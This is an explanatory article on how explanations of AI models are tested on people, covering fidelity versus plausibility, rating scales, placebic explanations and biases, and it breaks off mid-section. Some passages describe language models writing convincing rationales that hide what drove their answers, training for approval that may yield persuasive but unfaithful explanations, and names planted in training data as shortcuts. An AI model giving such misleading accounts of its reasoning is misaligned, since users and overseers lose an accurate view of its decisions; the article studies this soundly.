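# Testing explanations of AI models on people: biased judgements, information transfer rate and the missing ground truth

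## What explanations of AI models are and how people are asked to judge them

Explainable AI is the part of machine learning research that aims to explain to people why a model gave its output. People need these explanations because a training procedure sets the parameters of a modern AI model, rather than a person writing its rules by hand. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and a person who reads through them learns almost nothing about why the model called one film review positive and another negative. An explanation is anything offered to a person as the reason for a model's output, such as highlighted words, a heatmap over an image, or a written chain of reasoning.

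Researchers have not agreed on a tighter definition of an explanation. In *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) collected several definitions and proposed their own, in which an explanation answers a "why" question by combining evidence from the model with an interpretation of that evidence. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, still found no consensus on what counts as an explanation.

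Many systems work well without explanations. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) gave the example of sorting letters by postal code, where people trust the output because the problem is well studied. They argued that explanations become useful when a system's builders cannot write down everything they want from it. Nobody can list every situation in which a car has to be safe, or every kind of discrimination a lender has to avoid. A person who can see the model's reasons can check them against these unwritten requirements, provided the reasons shown are the ones the model actually used.

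### One review, two explanations

Take a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and an invented review: "Spielberg returns with an enjoyable film, close to a masterpiece." The output is "positive". A developer might offer a user either of these as the reason:

- a word highlight: Spielberg returns with an **enjoyable** film, close to a **masterpiece**.
- a written rationale: "The reviewer enjoyed the film and ranks it near a masterpiece, which is strong praise."

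The highlight is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. A simple way to get the scores is to delete each word in turn, rerun the model and record how far the probability of "positive" falls. In Rizzo and colleagues' terms, the scores are the evidence, and the assumption that a high-scoring word mattered to the model is the interpretation.

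A written rationale can come from a separate text generator, but since large language models arrived, it has more often come from the model that produced the output. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call this second kind of rationale a self-explanation in *From Plausible to Actionable*. Much of the appeal of self-explanations is that people can read them without technical training.

### Fidelity and plausibility

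An explanation has two important properties that are easy to confuse. Fidelity is how accurately it reflects what drove the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing it is to a person, whether or not it is true of the model. Most papers on language models call fidelity "faithfulness", and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats soundness, faithfulness and correctness as the same thing. Some papers also use "fidelity" more narrowly, for how closely a small stand-in model reproduces the outputs of the large one.

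A little arithmetic shows how the two properties come apart. One of the simplest text classifiers, a logistic regression on word counts, holds one weight per word, adds up the weights of the words in the review to get a sum *s*, and turns the sum into a probability of "positive":

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Suppose one such model, the praise classifier, has a weight of 1.2 for "enjoyable", 1.4 for "masterpiece" and zero for every other word in the review. The weights sum to 2.6, which gives a probability of 93%. Without "masterpiece", the probability drops to 77%. Suppose another model, the name classifier, has a weight of 2.6 for "Spielberg" and zero for every other word. It gives the same review exactly the same probability, but bases it only on the director's name.

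Each classifier can come with either of two highlights, which fills all four combinations:

| | Faithful | Not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Praise classifier, with "enjoyable" and "masterpiece" highlighted | Name classifier, with "enjoyable" and "masterpiece" highlighted |
| Implausible | Name classifier, with "Spielberg" highlighted | Praise classifier, with "Spielberg" highlighted |

A person who sees only the review, the output and the highlight can tell the rows of this table apart but not the columns, so human approval alone cannot establish fidelity. The same is true of the written rationale, which reads equally well next to both classifiers but is accurate only for the praise classifier.

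The name classifier is only a slight exaggeration. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a logistic regression of this kind to sentences from film reviews. The words that pushed strongly towards "positive" included "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also "animated" and "spielberg". The name of the actor Steven Seagal pushed more strongly towards "negative" than the word "failure" did.

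Language models also learn such shortcuts. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify film reviews after placing one actor's name in some of the positive reviews and another's in some of the negative ones. These made up 0.3% of the training set. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original names to 54% when the researchers swapped in the actor from the negative reviews. The reverse swap reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%. When the planted names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name. Highlighting the actor's name would accurately explain many of such a model's outputs, but most readers would find that explanation absurd.

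Plausibility depends on both the explanation and its reader, and Herrewijnen and colleagues complain that studies tend to overlook this. Somebody who knows Spielberg's record might find his name a sensible clue, even if most readers would not. A layperson may accept a medical rationale full of technical terms when a doctor would immediately see that its reasoning is flawed.

Fidelity comes in degrees. An explanation is shorter and simpler than the computation behind the output, so it always leaves something out. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) expected that a strictly faithful explanation would probably never be found. They proposed asking instead whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. A highlight on "enjoyable" alone would be a partly faithful account of the praise classifier.

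Explanations are worrying when they are plausible but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the explanation and takes it for the model's reasoning. An implausible explanation would at least have made the judge suspicious.

### The missing ground truth

Telling the columns of the table apart requires ground truth, meaning the model's actual reasons, known independently of the explanation being tested. It exists for the two toy classifiers, because anyone can read their weights, but nobody has a comparable list of reasons for a large neural network. People want the explanation because they do not know the model's reasons, so they cannot check the explanation against them. As Jacovi and Goldberg write of human judges, "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary."

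The output doesn't show how the model reached it either. Rizzo and colleagues imagine an image classifier that separates zebras from salmon. It could use stripes and gills or savanna and river, and a correct answer is consistent with both. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), the researchers reversed the numerical rating in 100 film reviews, so that a 1 became a 9, and the sentiment classifier changed its output for 34% of them. If the Spielberg review also contained "9/10", the rating would be a third possible reason for "positive", and the output would not show which reason was responsible.

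Several things can be mistaken for ground truth about how a model reached its answer. The correct label for the review tells a researcher whether the model was right, but a model can be right for a silly reason, and an explanation can accurately describe how a model went wrong. Words that human annotators highlight show what people would rely on, which may differ from what the model used. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses one explanation method to supply the answers for another. It uses a feature attribution method to find the most influential word in each text and builds "pseudo-ground truth" from it, on the grounds that fully faithful explanations are unavailable. This is a reasonable way to get training data, but an answer key built this way would include every mistake the attribution method makes.

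Faithfulness is even harder to judge when a language model explains its own answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the model writes its rationale by the same process that produced the answer, with no access to information about how that process ran. Asking for the rationale can change the answer. The same prompt can also yield different answers and rationales on different runs, so it is not obvious which computation the explanation should be faithful to.

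Researchers can get around the problem by building a known reason into the model, as Eshuijs and colleagues did with their actors. This gives them a fact about the model that doesn't depend on the explanation, but they are then studying a model they have altered.

### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers test explanations of AI models indirectly because there is no ground truth to compare them with. The usual classification of these tests comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim, who sorted them by how closely they resemble real use.

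Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users on a real task. If the explanations are meant to help doctors diagnose patients, researchers have doctors use them and check whether the diagnoses improve. Doshi-Velez and Kim also wanted a comparison with explanations written by people, which is a fairer baseline than no explanation. These studies are slow and expensive, and experts are hard to recruit.

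Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) told participants that a machine learning system had studied the food preferences of aliens. Each participant saw a setting such as a snowy weekend, a set of rules describing one alien's tastes and a list of recommended ingredients, then judged whether the recommendation was good. The study used aliens so that participants' own knowledge of food wouldn't affect their answers. Extra lines and newly defined concepts slowed people down far more than repeated terms did. The researchers wrote the rules themselves, without using a model, so this kind of experiment can measure how easily people follow an explanation but not its fidelity to a model.

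Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A program computes a number that stands in for quality, such as the explanation's length or a fidelity score based on how the output changes when the highlighted words are deleted. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this method most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the number tracks something people need. According to Moshkovitz and colleagues, the field mostly skips that check and treats the levels of evaluation separately.

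For the film classifier, an application-grounded study might recruit review-site staff who use its labels every day. A human-grounded study might pay members of the public to guess the label from the highlight, and a functionally grounded study would just run the deletion program over ten thousand reviews.

### What a study can ask a person

Studies with people also differ in the question participants answer, which determines what researchers can check the answers against. Four questions are common.

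- Is this explanation good? The participant rates an explanation or picks the better of two, as in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), where 166 people compared highlighted words with a narrative written by a language model, both meant to explain a classifier that detects fake reviews. The result is an opinion, and the researcher has nothing to mark it against.
- What will the model output? The participant predicts the output for a given input (forward simulation), or predicts how it would change if the input were different (counterfactual simulation). The researcher marks the prediction by running the model.
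- What is the right decision? The participant settles a case, for instance whether a review is favourable, with the model's output and the explanation on the screen. The researcher compares the decisions with the correct answers, and with the decisions of people who saw no explanation.
- What is wrong with this model? The participant looks for a fault, such as a habit of relying on directors' names. To mark the answer the researcher has to know the fault already, often from having planted it.

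In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked people to work out a system's response, verify a suggested response, and say whether the correctness of that response would change if the input changed.

The questions people are asked about explanations are not interchangeable, and mixing them up has made the findings harder to interpret. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a 2024 survey of user studies by Rong and colleagues, who found inconsistent results on trust, usability, understanding and how well people and models perform together. They attributed the inconsistency mainly to the variety of methods.

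### How rare these studies are

Most papers on explainable AI never test their explanations on people, though estimates of how many do vary widely. The most quoted figure comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, by Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025). Working with a librarian, they found 18,254 papers on explainability from the past decade, of which 128, or 0.7%, contained a study with people. A year later, Moshkovitz and colleagues reported user studies in 11% of 617 papers. In the same sample, 56% claimed to have tested fidelity.

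The two samples have little in common. Suh and colleagues searched Scopus, a large bibliographic database, for papers whose title or abstract mentioned explainable AI or a close synonym. They then read only the 253 whose title or abstract also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Two features of this method lower the percentage. A paper that mentions its user study only in the body counts as having none, and the total of 18,254 includes everything that matched the keywords, even work that wasn't meant to explain a model to anyone.

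Moshkovitz and colleagues took papers that primarily claim to study explainability from six editions of three leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), held between 2023 and 2025. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. A user study anywhere in the paper could count. The model's answers agreed with the researchers' own in 88% of 25 spot checks, which is too few to estimate the error rate precisely. The researchers left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. When they ran the same procedure on 2025 papers from a computer vision conference and a language processing conference, the share with a user study was 19 to 20%.

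So 0.7% is best read as a lower bound. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 papers from that field alone, which makes a worldwide total of 128 seem too low. Suh and colleagues also cite a 2023 review by Nauta and colleagues, which found that one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences included tests with users. Among papers that are really about explaining models, the share that include such tests seems more likely to be between a tenth and a fifth.

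Of the 128 studies Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many essentially asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether they thought the thing was explainable.

People check explanations even less carefully outside published papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used methods for explaining a trained model. Four had run a user study to check whether the explanations were correct. Five had run no check and assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations.

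## Ratings: what approval of an explanation measures

The most direct way to test an explanation on people is to ask them what they think of it. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) found that much of the literature measured satisfaction with questionnaires and interviews. Both methods are cheap, work equally well for highlights, heatmaps and written rationales, and require no access to the model's internals. But because rating studies don't examine those internals, it is hard to say what a high rating shows about the model.

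### How a rating study works

Suppose a developer wants to know whether people find word highlights a good explanation of a film review classifier. The developer picks perhaps twenty reviews, runs the classifier on them and saves each review with its label and highlights. The choice of reviews can affect the result, since highlights may look more sensible on reviews the classifier got right than on those it got wrong.

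Each participant reads the reviews with their labels and highlights, then fills in a questionnaire, often the Explanation Satisfaction Scale from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). The scale has eight statements about the explanation, such as that it "is satisfying" or "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the system. Others concern its detail, completeness and usefulness. Participants answer each on a five-point scale from "I disagree strongly" to "I agree strongly", so the total ranges from 8 to 40.

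A total of 31 means little by itself, so the developer needs something to compare it with. One group could see highlights and another written rationales, or every participant could see both in random order. Some studies include a group that sees no explanation and answers questions about the system as a whole instead. The developer compares the average totals and calculates a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the kind of explanation had no effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

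Hoffman and colleagues also wrote a yes-or-no checklist for researchers to judge an explanation before anyone has used it. They wanted people other than the system's builders to fill it in. The checklist covers nearly the same qualities as the satisfaction scale, but the scale is for users who have already worked with the system.

Researchers still use the scale, often with small wording changes. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) combined a version about "the machine learner" with a questionnaire on trust in automation. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) gave all its participants a version about "the trained model".

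### Evidence for the scale

Hoffman and colleagues defined explanation satisfaction as "the degree to which users feel that they understand the AI system". The scale is therefore meant to measure a feeling, and it could do so accurately without showing whether users understood the system. They also noted that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and that having to put their understanding into words can correct this.

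Hoffman and colleagues checked the scale in three ways. In one, they asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, whether each item was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. They dropped an item about irrelevant details that many respondents found confusing, leaving eight of the original nine. They then converted the answers into a ratio between −1 and 1, where anything above 0 means that more than half the respondents thought an item essential or useful. The averages ranged from 0.43 among people with doctorates to 0.60 among computer scientists. They considered this reasonably high agreement, although the threshold they cited was 0.50.

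The second check was Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer the items of a questionnaire. For *k* items it is:

α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

Alpha approaches 1 when people who agree with one item also tend to agree with the others, because the total score then varies far more than it would if the items were unrelated. The satisfaction scale reached 0.86, which is high. But alpha shows only that the answers are correlated, and eight versions of "do you like this?" would probably score well too.

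For the third check, eight volunteers rated good and bad explanations of familiar technology: cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone directions. Experts had helped write the good explanations, while the researchers wrote the bad ones, which were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual threshold (p just under 0.08).

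Two of the printed statistics are also odd. The F value, from which a p-value is calculated, appears as 0.455, which would give a p-value of about 0.5. An F of 4.55 would fit the reported result, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The figure of 42.75 is above 40, the highest possible total on the published scale, which suggests that the volunteers used a different version. Hoffman and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the scale was valid and discussed it again in a journal article, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023).

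Even with better statistics, the scale could fail to detect a wrong explanation. In one of the bad explanations, a computer predicts a hurricane's path by looking up past hurricanes that began in the same place and choosing the path they took most often. This is wrong, but it is clear and easy to follow. A volunteer who knew nothing about weather models had no way to spot the error, so they could reasonably have given it a high rating.

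Other questionnaires have similar weaknesses. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) notes that the ten-item System Causability Scale was supported by only one small medical pilot study. In the experiment on fake reviews, *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* used six separate scales, including satisfaction, trust, understandability and persuasiveness. Each was internally consistent, with alphas between 0.71 and 0.88, but the scales failed a test of discriminant validity because answers on different scales correlated too closely to count as measurements of different things. The researchers kept the six apart anyway, partly because earlier work treats them as distinct, but a simpler reading is that participants formed a general impression and reported it several times.

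### Why approval does not show fidelity

Even a perfect satisfaction scale would not measure whether an explanation is true of the model. The same highlight can be shown for two models and be true of only one, as with the praise and name classifiers. Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that human judgements of an explanation's quality should therefore not be used to evaluate its faithfulness.

The rating can be written as *r*(*x*, *y*, *e*, *b*), where *x* is the input, *y* the output, *e* the explanation and *b* the rater's beliefs, including beliefs about what a good reason looks like. The model is not a variable because the rater never sees its computation. Replacing the model while keeping these four the same can change the explanation's fidelity but not its rating, so the rating measures plausibility.

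In another paper from the same year, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) invented an example that makes the problem harder to dismiss. Their classifier has a selector, which picks out some words, and a predictor, which gives the label. This design is supposed to guarantee faithful highlights because the predictor sees only the selected words.

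In this invented example, the input is the film review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The system highlights "disappointed" and outputs "negative". The selector chose that label because of "Iran", a word that often appeared in negative reviews. But it was also trained to imitate highlights made by people, who would avoid giving a country's name as a reason. It therefore highlights "disappointed", which reliably leads the predictor to the same label. If the review were about Hawaii, the output would be "positive".

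A second system might have a selector that ignores country names and picks "disappointed" because it expresses a complaint. Participants would see the same review, label and highlight from both systems, so they would have no reason to rate them differently. "Iran" would be a more accurate highlight for the first system but would probably get a worse rating. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" in the review would distinguish the systems, but this is an experiment on the model that no questionnaire can replace.

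A language model can write believable explanations for opposite answers to the same question. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives an example to illustrate an experimental method that Turpin and colleagues used in 2023. The prompt asked a model whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. When option B was "plausible", the model chose B and wrote that throw-ins are common in football and that Silva could certainly take one. With the options swapped, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and wrote that midfielders like Silva don't typically take throw-ins.

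Someone who knew little about football might approve of either rationale on its own. Comparing the two shows that the order of the options affected the answer, which neither rationale mentions.

Jacovi and Goldberg credit the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness partly to Bernease Herman, who used the word "persuasiveness" in 2017. Herman warned that explanations tuned to human preferences could end up persuading people instead of describing the model. The risk grows when developers use approval as a training target as well as a test. Reinforcement learning from human feedback comes close to this, since it uses people's judgements of a language model's outputs to steer its training. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this method helps models imitate human patterns of reasoning, and that pushing for more plausible explanations may make them less faithful.

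Jacovi and Goldberg view pursuing plausibility as an ethical issue. A user wants to understand how the model reached its decision, which is different from being persuaded that the decision is right. If the model is wrong, a convincing explanation makes an innocent mistake look more like a lie.

### Objections to the argument

Some raters have experience with the model. Someone who has used a film classifier for a year may have noticed that it calls nearly every Steven Seagal film bad, and would be suspicious if the explanation for the next one highlighted "wooden dialogue". This rater's beliefs include evidence about the model, so the rating may carry some information about the explanation's fidelity.

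This is a fair limit on the argument, but it applies to few actual studies. A participant who meets the system for the first time in a half-hour online session has no such experience. Jacovi and Goldberg also cite a 2019 study by Kaur and colleagues in which even experts tended to put too much trust in the faithfulness of explanations. If a person does know how the model behaves, asking them to predict its next output would test that knowledge more directly than asking how satisfied they are. Hoffman and colleagues recommended using more than one method to find out what users understand, and they listed prediction tasks among the options.

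A different reply is that fidelity doesn't always matter. A student who asks a language model to solve 2*x* + 5 = 15 needs clear, correct steps, and it makes little difference whether the model reached 5 the same way. Agarwal and colleagues agree that the importance of each property depends on the use. They contrast such cases with clinical decisions, where a doctor who accepts an unfaithful explanation without checking it could choose the wrong treatment. The algebra example works because the student is using the steps as a lesson in algebra rather than as an explanation of the model's output.

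Plausibility could still be indirect evidence of fidelity. If a model reasons much as people do, an accurate account of its reasons will look sensible to them. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) accept this for models that reason in plausible ways. But they point out that when a model's mechanism is strange, an explanation will score lower on a plausibility test for accurately showing the strangeness.

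Suppose people approve of a faithful explanation exactly when they find the model's real reason sensible, and let *q* be the share of cases in which they do. Let *a* be the probability that they approve of an unfaithful explanation. By Bayes' rule, approval multiplies the odds that the explanation is faithful by *q*/*a*.

Suppose an explanation is as likely as not to be faithful before anyone rates it. The figures below are invented:

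| Model and explanation method | *q* | *a* | Chance it is faithful, given approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible model, and a method whose errors look like noise | 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% |
| Sensible model, and a method that nearly always produces convincing text | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Less sensible model, and a method that nearly always produces convincing text | 0.6 | 0.9 | 40% |

So approval can be evidence for an explanation when the model is sensible and false explanations tend to look bad. When the explanation is a fluent written rationale, approval may be no evidence at all, or even slight evidence against it. A researcher can't tell which row applies without estimating *q* and *a*, which requires knowing the model's actual reasons in a fair number of cases.

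Wang and Wang built an extreme example of a model with a strange mechanism, using a linear classifier of handwritten digits simple enough that anyone can read its reasons from its weights. They changed the weights on the top left pixel so that it made the largest contribution to the score of every digit. Because all the scores rose by the same amount, the classifier still chose the same digits, and its accuracy stayed at 79.51%. They then checked how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the digit, where people would expect the important pixels to be. The result dropped from 100% to 0%, even though the explanation accurately reported the contributions both times. One could object that a contribution shared by every digit doesn't explain the choice between them, but the explanation failed the test because it reported the model's arithmetic correctly.

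### Empty explanations and the chess study

If raters respond mainly to whether something looks like a reason, they may approve of explanations that contain no information. Psychologists call such explanations placebic. The term comes from a 1978 study by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, in which people asked others to let them use a photocopier first. For small requests, saying that they had to make copies worked about as well as giving a real reason.

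Eiband, Buschek and colleagues applied the idea to software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), using a prototype app that gives nutrition recommendations. According to the summary in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), empty explanations increased trust and perceived understandability about as much as real ones, though the study was small.

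Shymanski and colleagues wanted to show that comparing an explanation with no explanation is too easy a test, because almost any coherent text would do better than none. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them chess puzzles involving forks and pins, two basic ways of attacking several pieces. In up to ten practice puzzles, a computer recommended the best move after a participant made a wrong one. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also got a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous." The third got an actionable one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." The researchers wrote all the explanations. Participants then attempted five test puzzles without help and rated nine statements about the practice, the computer agent and its explanations on a seven-point scale.

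Shymanski and colleagues found no significant difference between their three groups in satisfaction with the practice session (p = 0.504) or with the agent (p = 0.851). The averages were, if anything, higher in the group that got no explanations. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that most explanations raise satisfaction regardless of quality. The researchers suspect that the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred briefly whenever one appeared.

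The participants' ratings of the explanations' power did not differ significantly either (p = 0.213), but their performance on the test puzzles did. The researchers gave higher scores for puzzles that took fewer moves and less time. People given actionable explanations averaged 0.129, significantly higher (by about a quarter) than the 0.102 averaged by people given placebic ones. The group without explanations averaged 0.110, not significantly different from the actionable group.

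These results need some caution because the researchers discarded 163 of 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes, although the share was almost the same in each group. Only about thirty people per group answered the questionnaire, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference in satisfaction and doesn't prove that people found the explanations equally satisfying. Still, it shows that a researcher who had relied on the questionnaire would have missed a difference that turned up in the puzzles.

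The chess study also tested usefulness, which should be easier to notice than fidelity. Participants could see the fork on the board, but their ratings did not distinguish the explanation that named it. Nobody asked whether the chess program had relied on anything like the idea of a fork, and the participants could not have known.

Shymanski and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Nourani and colleagues in which explanations that went against people's expectations could lower their estimate of the model's accuracy. An empty explanation may avoid this effect because it gives people nothing to disagree with.

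### Heatmaps that look right

An explanation can look sensible and still be almost unrelated to what a model has learned. The best-known demonstration is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), in which Adebayo and colleagues studied saliency maps, heatmaps meant to show which pixels mattered to an image classifier's output. One of their models was Inception v3, a neural network trained to recognise objects in photographs. They replaced its learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working backwards, and made new maps at each stage.

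Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on this learning should change beyond recognition. Some methods passed this test, including plain gradients, which measure how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the output. Guided backpropagation, which traces the output back through the network and keeps only positive signals, failed because its maps still followed the outlines of the object in the photograph. Such maps looked similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that finds outlines without using the classifier.

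Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by eye and with similarity scores, without asking participants for ratings. In a rating study, a person who saw a photograph of a bird, the label "bird" and a map tracing the bird's outline would have little reason to rate the map poorly, whether it came from the trained network or the scrambled one.

Wang and Wang produced something like the reverse case in 2022. They took VGG-16, an image network, while it was untrained and its weights were random, and altered each photograph until the network classified it correctly. The alterations were too small for people to see. Accuracy rose from 0.1% on the original photographs to more than 99.9% on the altered ones, compared with 72% for a trained version on the originals.

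They then made heatmaps for both networks with Grad-CAM, a widely used method that highlights regions of an image. The maps for the trained network covered the objects neatly, while those for the untrained network looked much less convincing. The untrained network has learned nothing about objects and is responding to an invisible pattern, so an odd-looking map may be the more accurate one. A person who sees what seems to be the same photograph with the same correct label would probably blame the explanation method for the poor map.

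### Reading intentions into a highlight

Ratings are also hard to interpret because people have to decide for themselves what a highlight means. Jacovi and Goldberg listed several possible readings, two of which contradict each other. The highlighted words might be a summary that the model made before deciding, containing everything the decision depended on, or they might be supporting evidence that it picked out afterwards.

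One example is a long, mixed review of a plastic book holder, which two imaginary systems both label "positive". One highlights only the word "nice". The other highlights enough of the review to read like a summary. A reader who sees the single word may suspect that the system had already decided on the label. The longer highlight suggests that the system condensed the review and then based its label on what was left. In both cases the reader attributes a purpose to the system, much as participants in a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel attributed emotions and intentions to moving shapes.

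Jacovi and Goldberg call this social attribution, and they argue that even a faithful highlight can mislead people if the purpose they attribute to it doesn't match how the system works. Two raters could both give a highlight four out of five while believing incompatible things about the model, and the average wouldn't show the disagreement.

Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether highlights could carry information in ways no reader would expect. They took existing systems that first select words and then predict a label from them, and trained a separate neural network to guess each system's output from only the positions of the highlighted words. On film reviews, where random guessing would be right half the time, the network was right 69% of the time for a system that Lei and colleagues designed in 2016 and 54% of the time for a newer one. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that this doesn't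 prove the systems' predictors use the positions, but it does mean that part of the signal could lie in where the highlights fall, while people judge the explanation by what the highlighted words mean.

### What ratings are good for

Ratings are still useful as a quick way to find out whether people give up halfway through an explanation, since even an accurate one doesn't help them if they do. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* reports research in which more complex explanations lowered people's satisfaction. Low satisfaction is a good reason to improve the presentation, but not to replace a complicated, faithful explanation with a simple false one.

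Ratings are easiest to interpret when the explanations being compared have the same content. If one group sees a classifier's word scores as highlights and another sees the same scores as a bar chart, the two explanations are equally faithful, so any difference in ratings must come from the presentation or from chance.

According to a review by Lopes and colleagues, cited in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), satisfaction ratings are more useful from experts who know the subject and the system than from laypeople, whose satisfaction may not reflect an explanation's quality. But even an expert can't tell from a sound rationale whether the model used it.

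According to *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021), an explanation should increase trust only where the increase is justified. A developer could therefore test the same explanation method on an accurate classifier and a poor one. If the explanations work, people's trust should rise for the accurate classifier and fall for the poor one. In a study that used only the accurate classifier, any increase in trust would look like a success, even if the explanations merely reassured people.

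Finally, ratings can show how readily people accept a false explanation, as long as the researcher knows that it is false. With a classifier as simple as the one that relied on Spielberg's name, a researcher could show half the participants the true highlight and the other half a highlight on "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". If the false highlight got the higher rating, the developer would know not to rely on users to catch this kind of error.

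## Experiments on confirmation bias and prior belief

People judge an explanation partly by what they already believe. Researchers can measure this effect by varying whether a model, a highlight or a conclusion agrees with what participants expect, and checking whether their answers change. The results are easy to misread because papers use the term "confirmation bias" for several different mistakes, including one that researchers themselves make.

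### Whose belief, and about what

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* defines confirmation bias as the researcher's mistake of checking an explanation method against what people would consider the right reasons, without investigating whether the model used those reasons.

The textbook's example comes from the 2017 paper that introduced integrated gradients, a feature attribution method. The paper reports that the results "make intuitive sense" because the method attributed the German word "und" mostly to the English "and", and "morgen" mostly to "morning". Anyone translating the sentence would make the same connections, but the model might not have. If it had chosen "und" because the word fell between two nouns, an accurate explanation would have highlighted the nouns and looked worse.

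It is easy to make the same mistake with heatmaps, as Wang and Wang's test with boxes around handwritten digits illustrated. In tests of class activation mapping, an earlier heatmap method, a heatmap succeeded if a box around its largest highlighted region overlapped enough with a reference box around the object. A heatmap can pass such a test by highlighting the dog in a photograph, even if the classifier recognised the dog by its lead.

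A researcher who judges explanations by whether they look right has trouble with surprising ones. The method may have failed, or it may have correctly exposed a fault in the model, and the researcher can't tell which by looking at the heatmap. Discarding every explanation that looks odd would remove those that could reveal a fault or show the model using a pattern people haven't noticed.

Participants show their own confirmation bias when they accept an explanation because it supports a view they already hold. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), one participant wrote that the explanations hadn't changed their opinion much. They had leaned towards believing the claim from the start, and the claim's clear account of cause and effect made them surer. The researchers took this as a sign of possible confirmation bias. Another participant preferred one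 explanation at first, but found gaps in its reasoning and was swayed by a second. These comments show that both reactions occur, but not how often, and people aren't always good at reporting what changed their minds.

Belief bias is narrower. It means judging reasoning by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by whether it holds. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, illustrate it with two arguments from a 2014 psychology paper:

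- Every bird is an animal, and no animal can fly. Therefore no bird can fly.
- Every cat is an animal, and no animal can fly. Therefore no cat can fly.

Both arguments are valid because their conclusions follow from their premises, and both share the false premise that no animals can fly. Yet people call the argument about birds invalid more often. Its conclusion is obviously false, while the conclusion about cats is true.

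Someone reading a written rationale could make the same mistake, overlooking a missing step because they agree with the model's answer or finding fault with sound reasoning because they disagree. González and colleagues cite research showing that time pressure makes belief bias worse. This matters for studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people can earn more per hour by working quickly.

Over-reliance, which means following a model's output when it is wrong, can have the opposite effect to confirmation bias. If a reader correctly thinks a film review is favourable but switches after a classifier labels it negative, confirmation bias can't be the reason, because the reader has abandoned a prior view. But if the reader wrongly thought the review was negative from the start and the classifier gave it the same label, either tendency could explain why they didn't reconsider.

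### Recording the first opinion

To tell these tendencies apart, researchers need to know what people thought before they saw the model's output. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) had participants estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with help from an AI system. Participants made half of the estimates under time pressure. Having two estimates per image lets researchers compare cases where the AI repeated a person's error with cases where it contradicted a good estimate.

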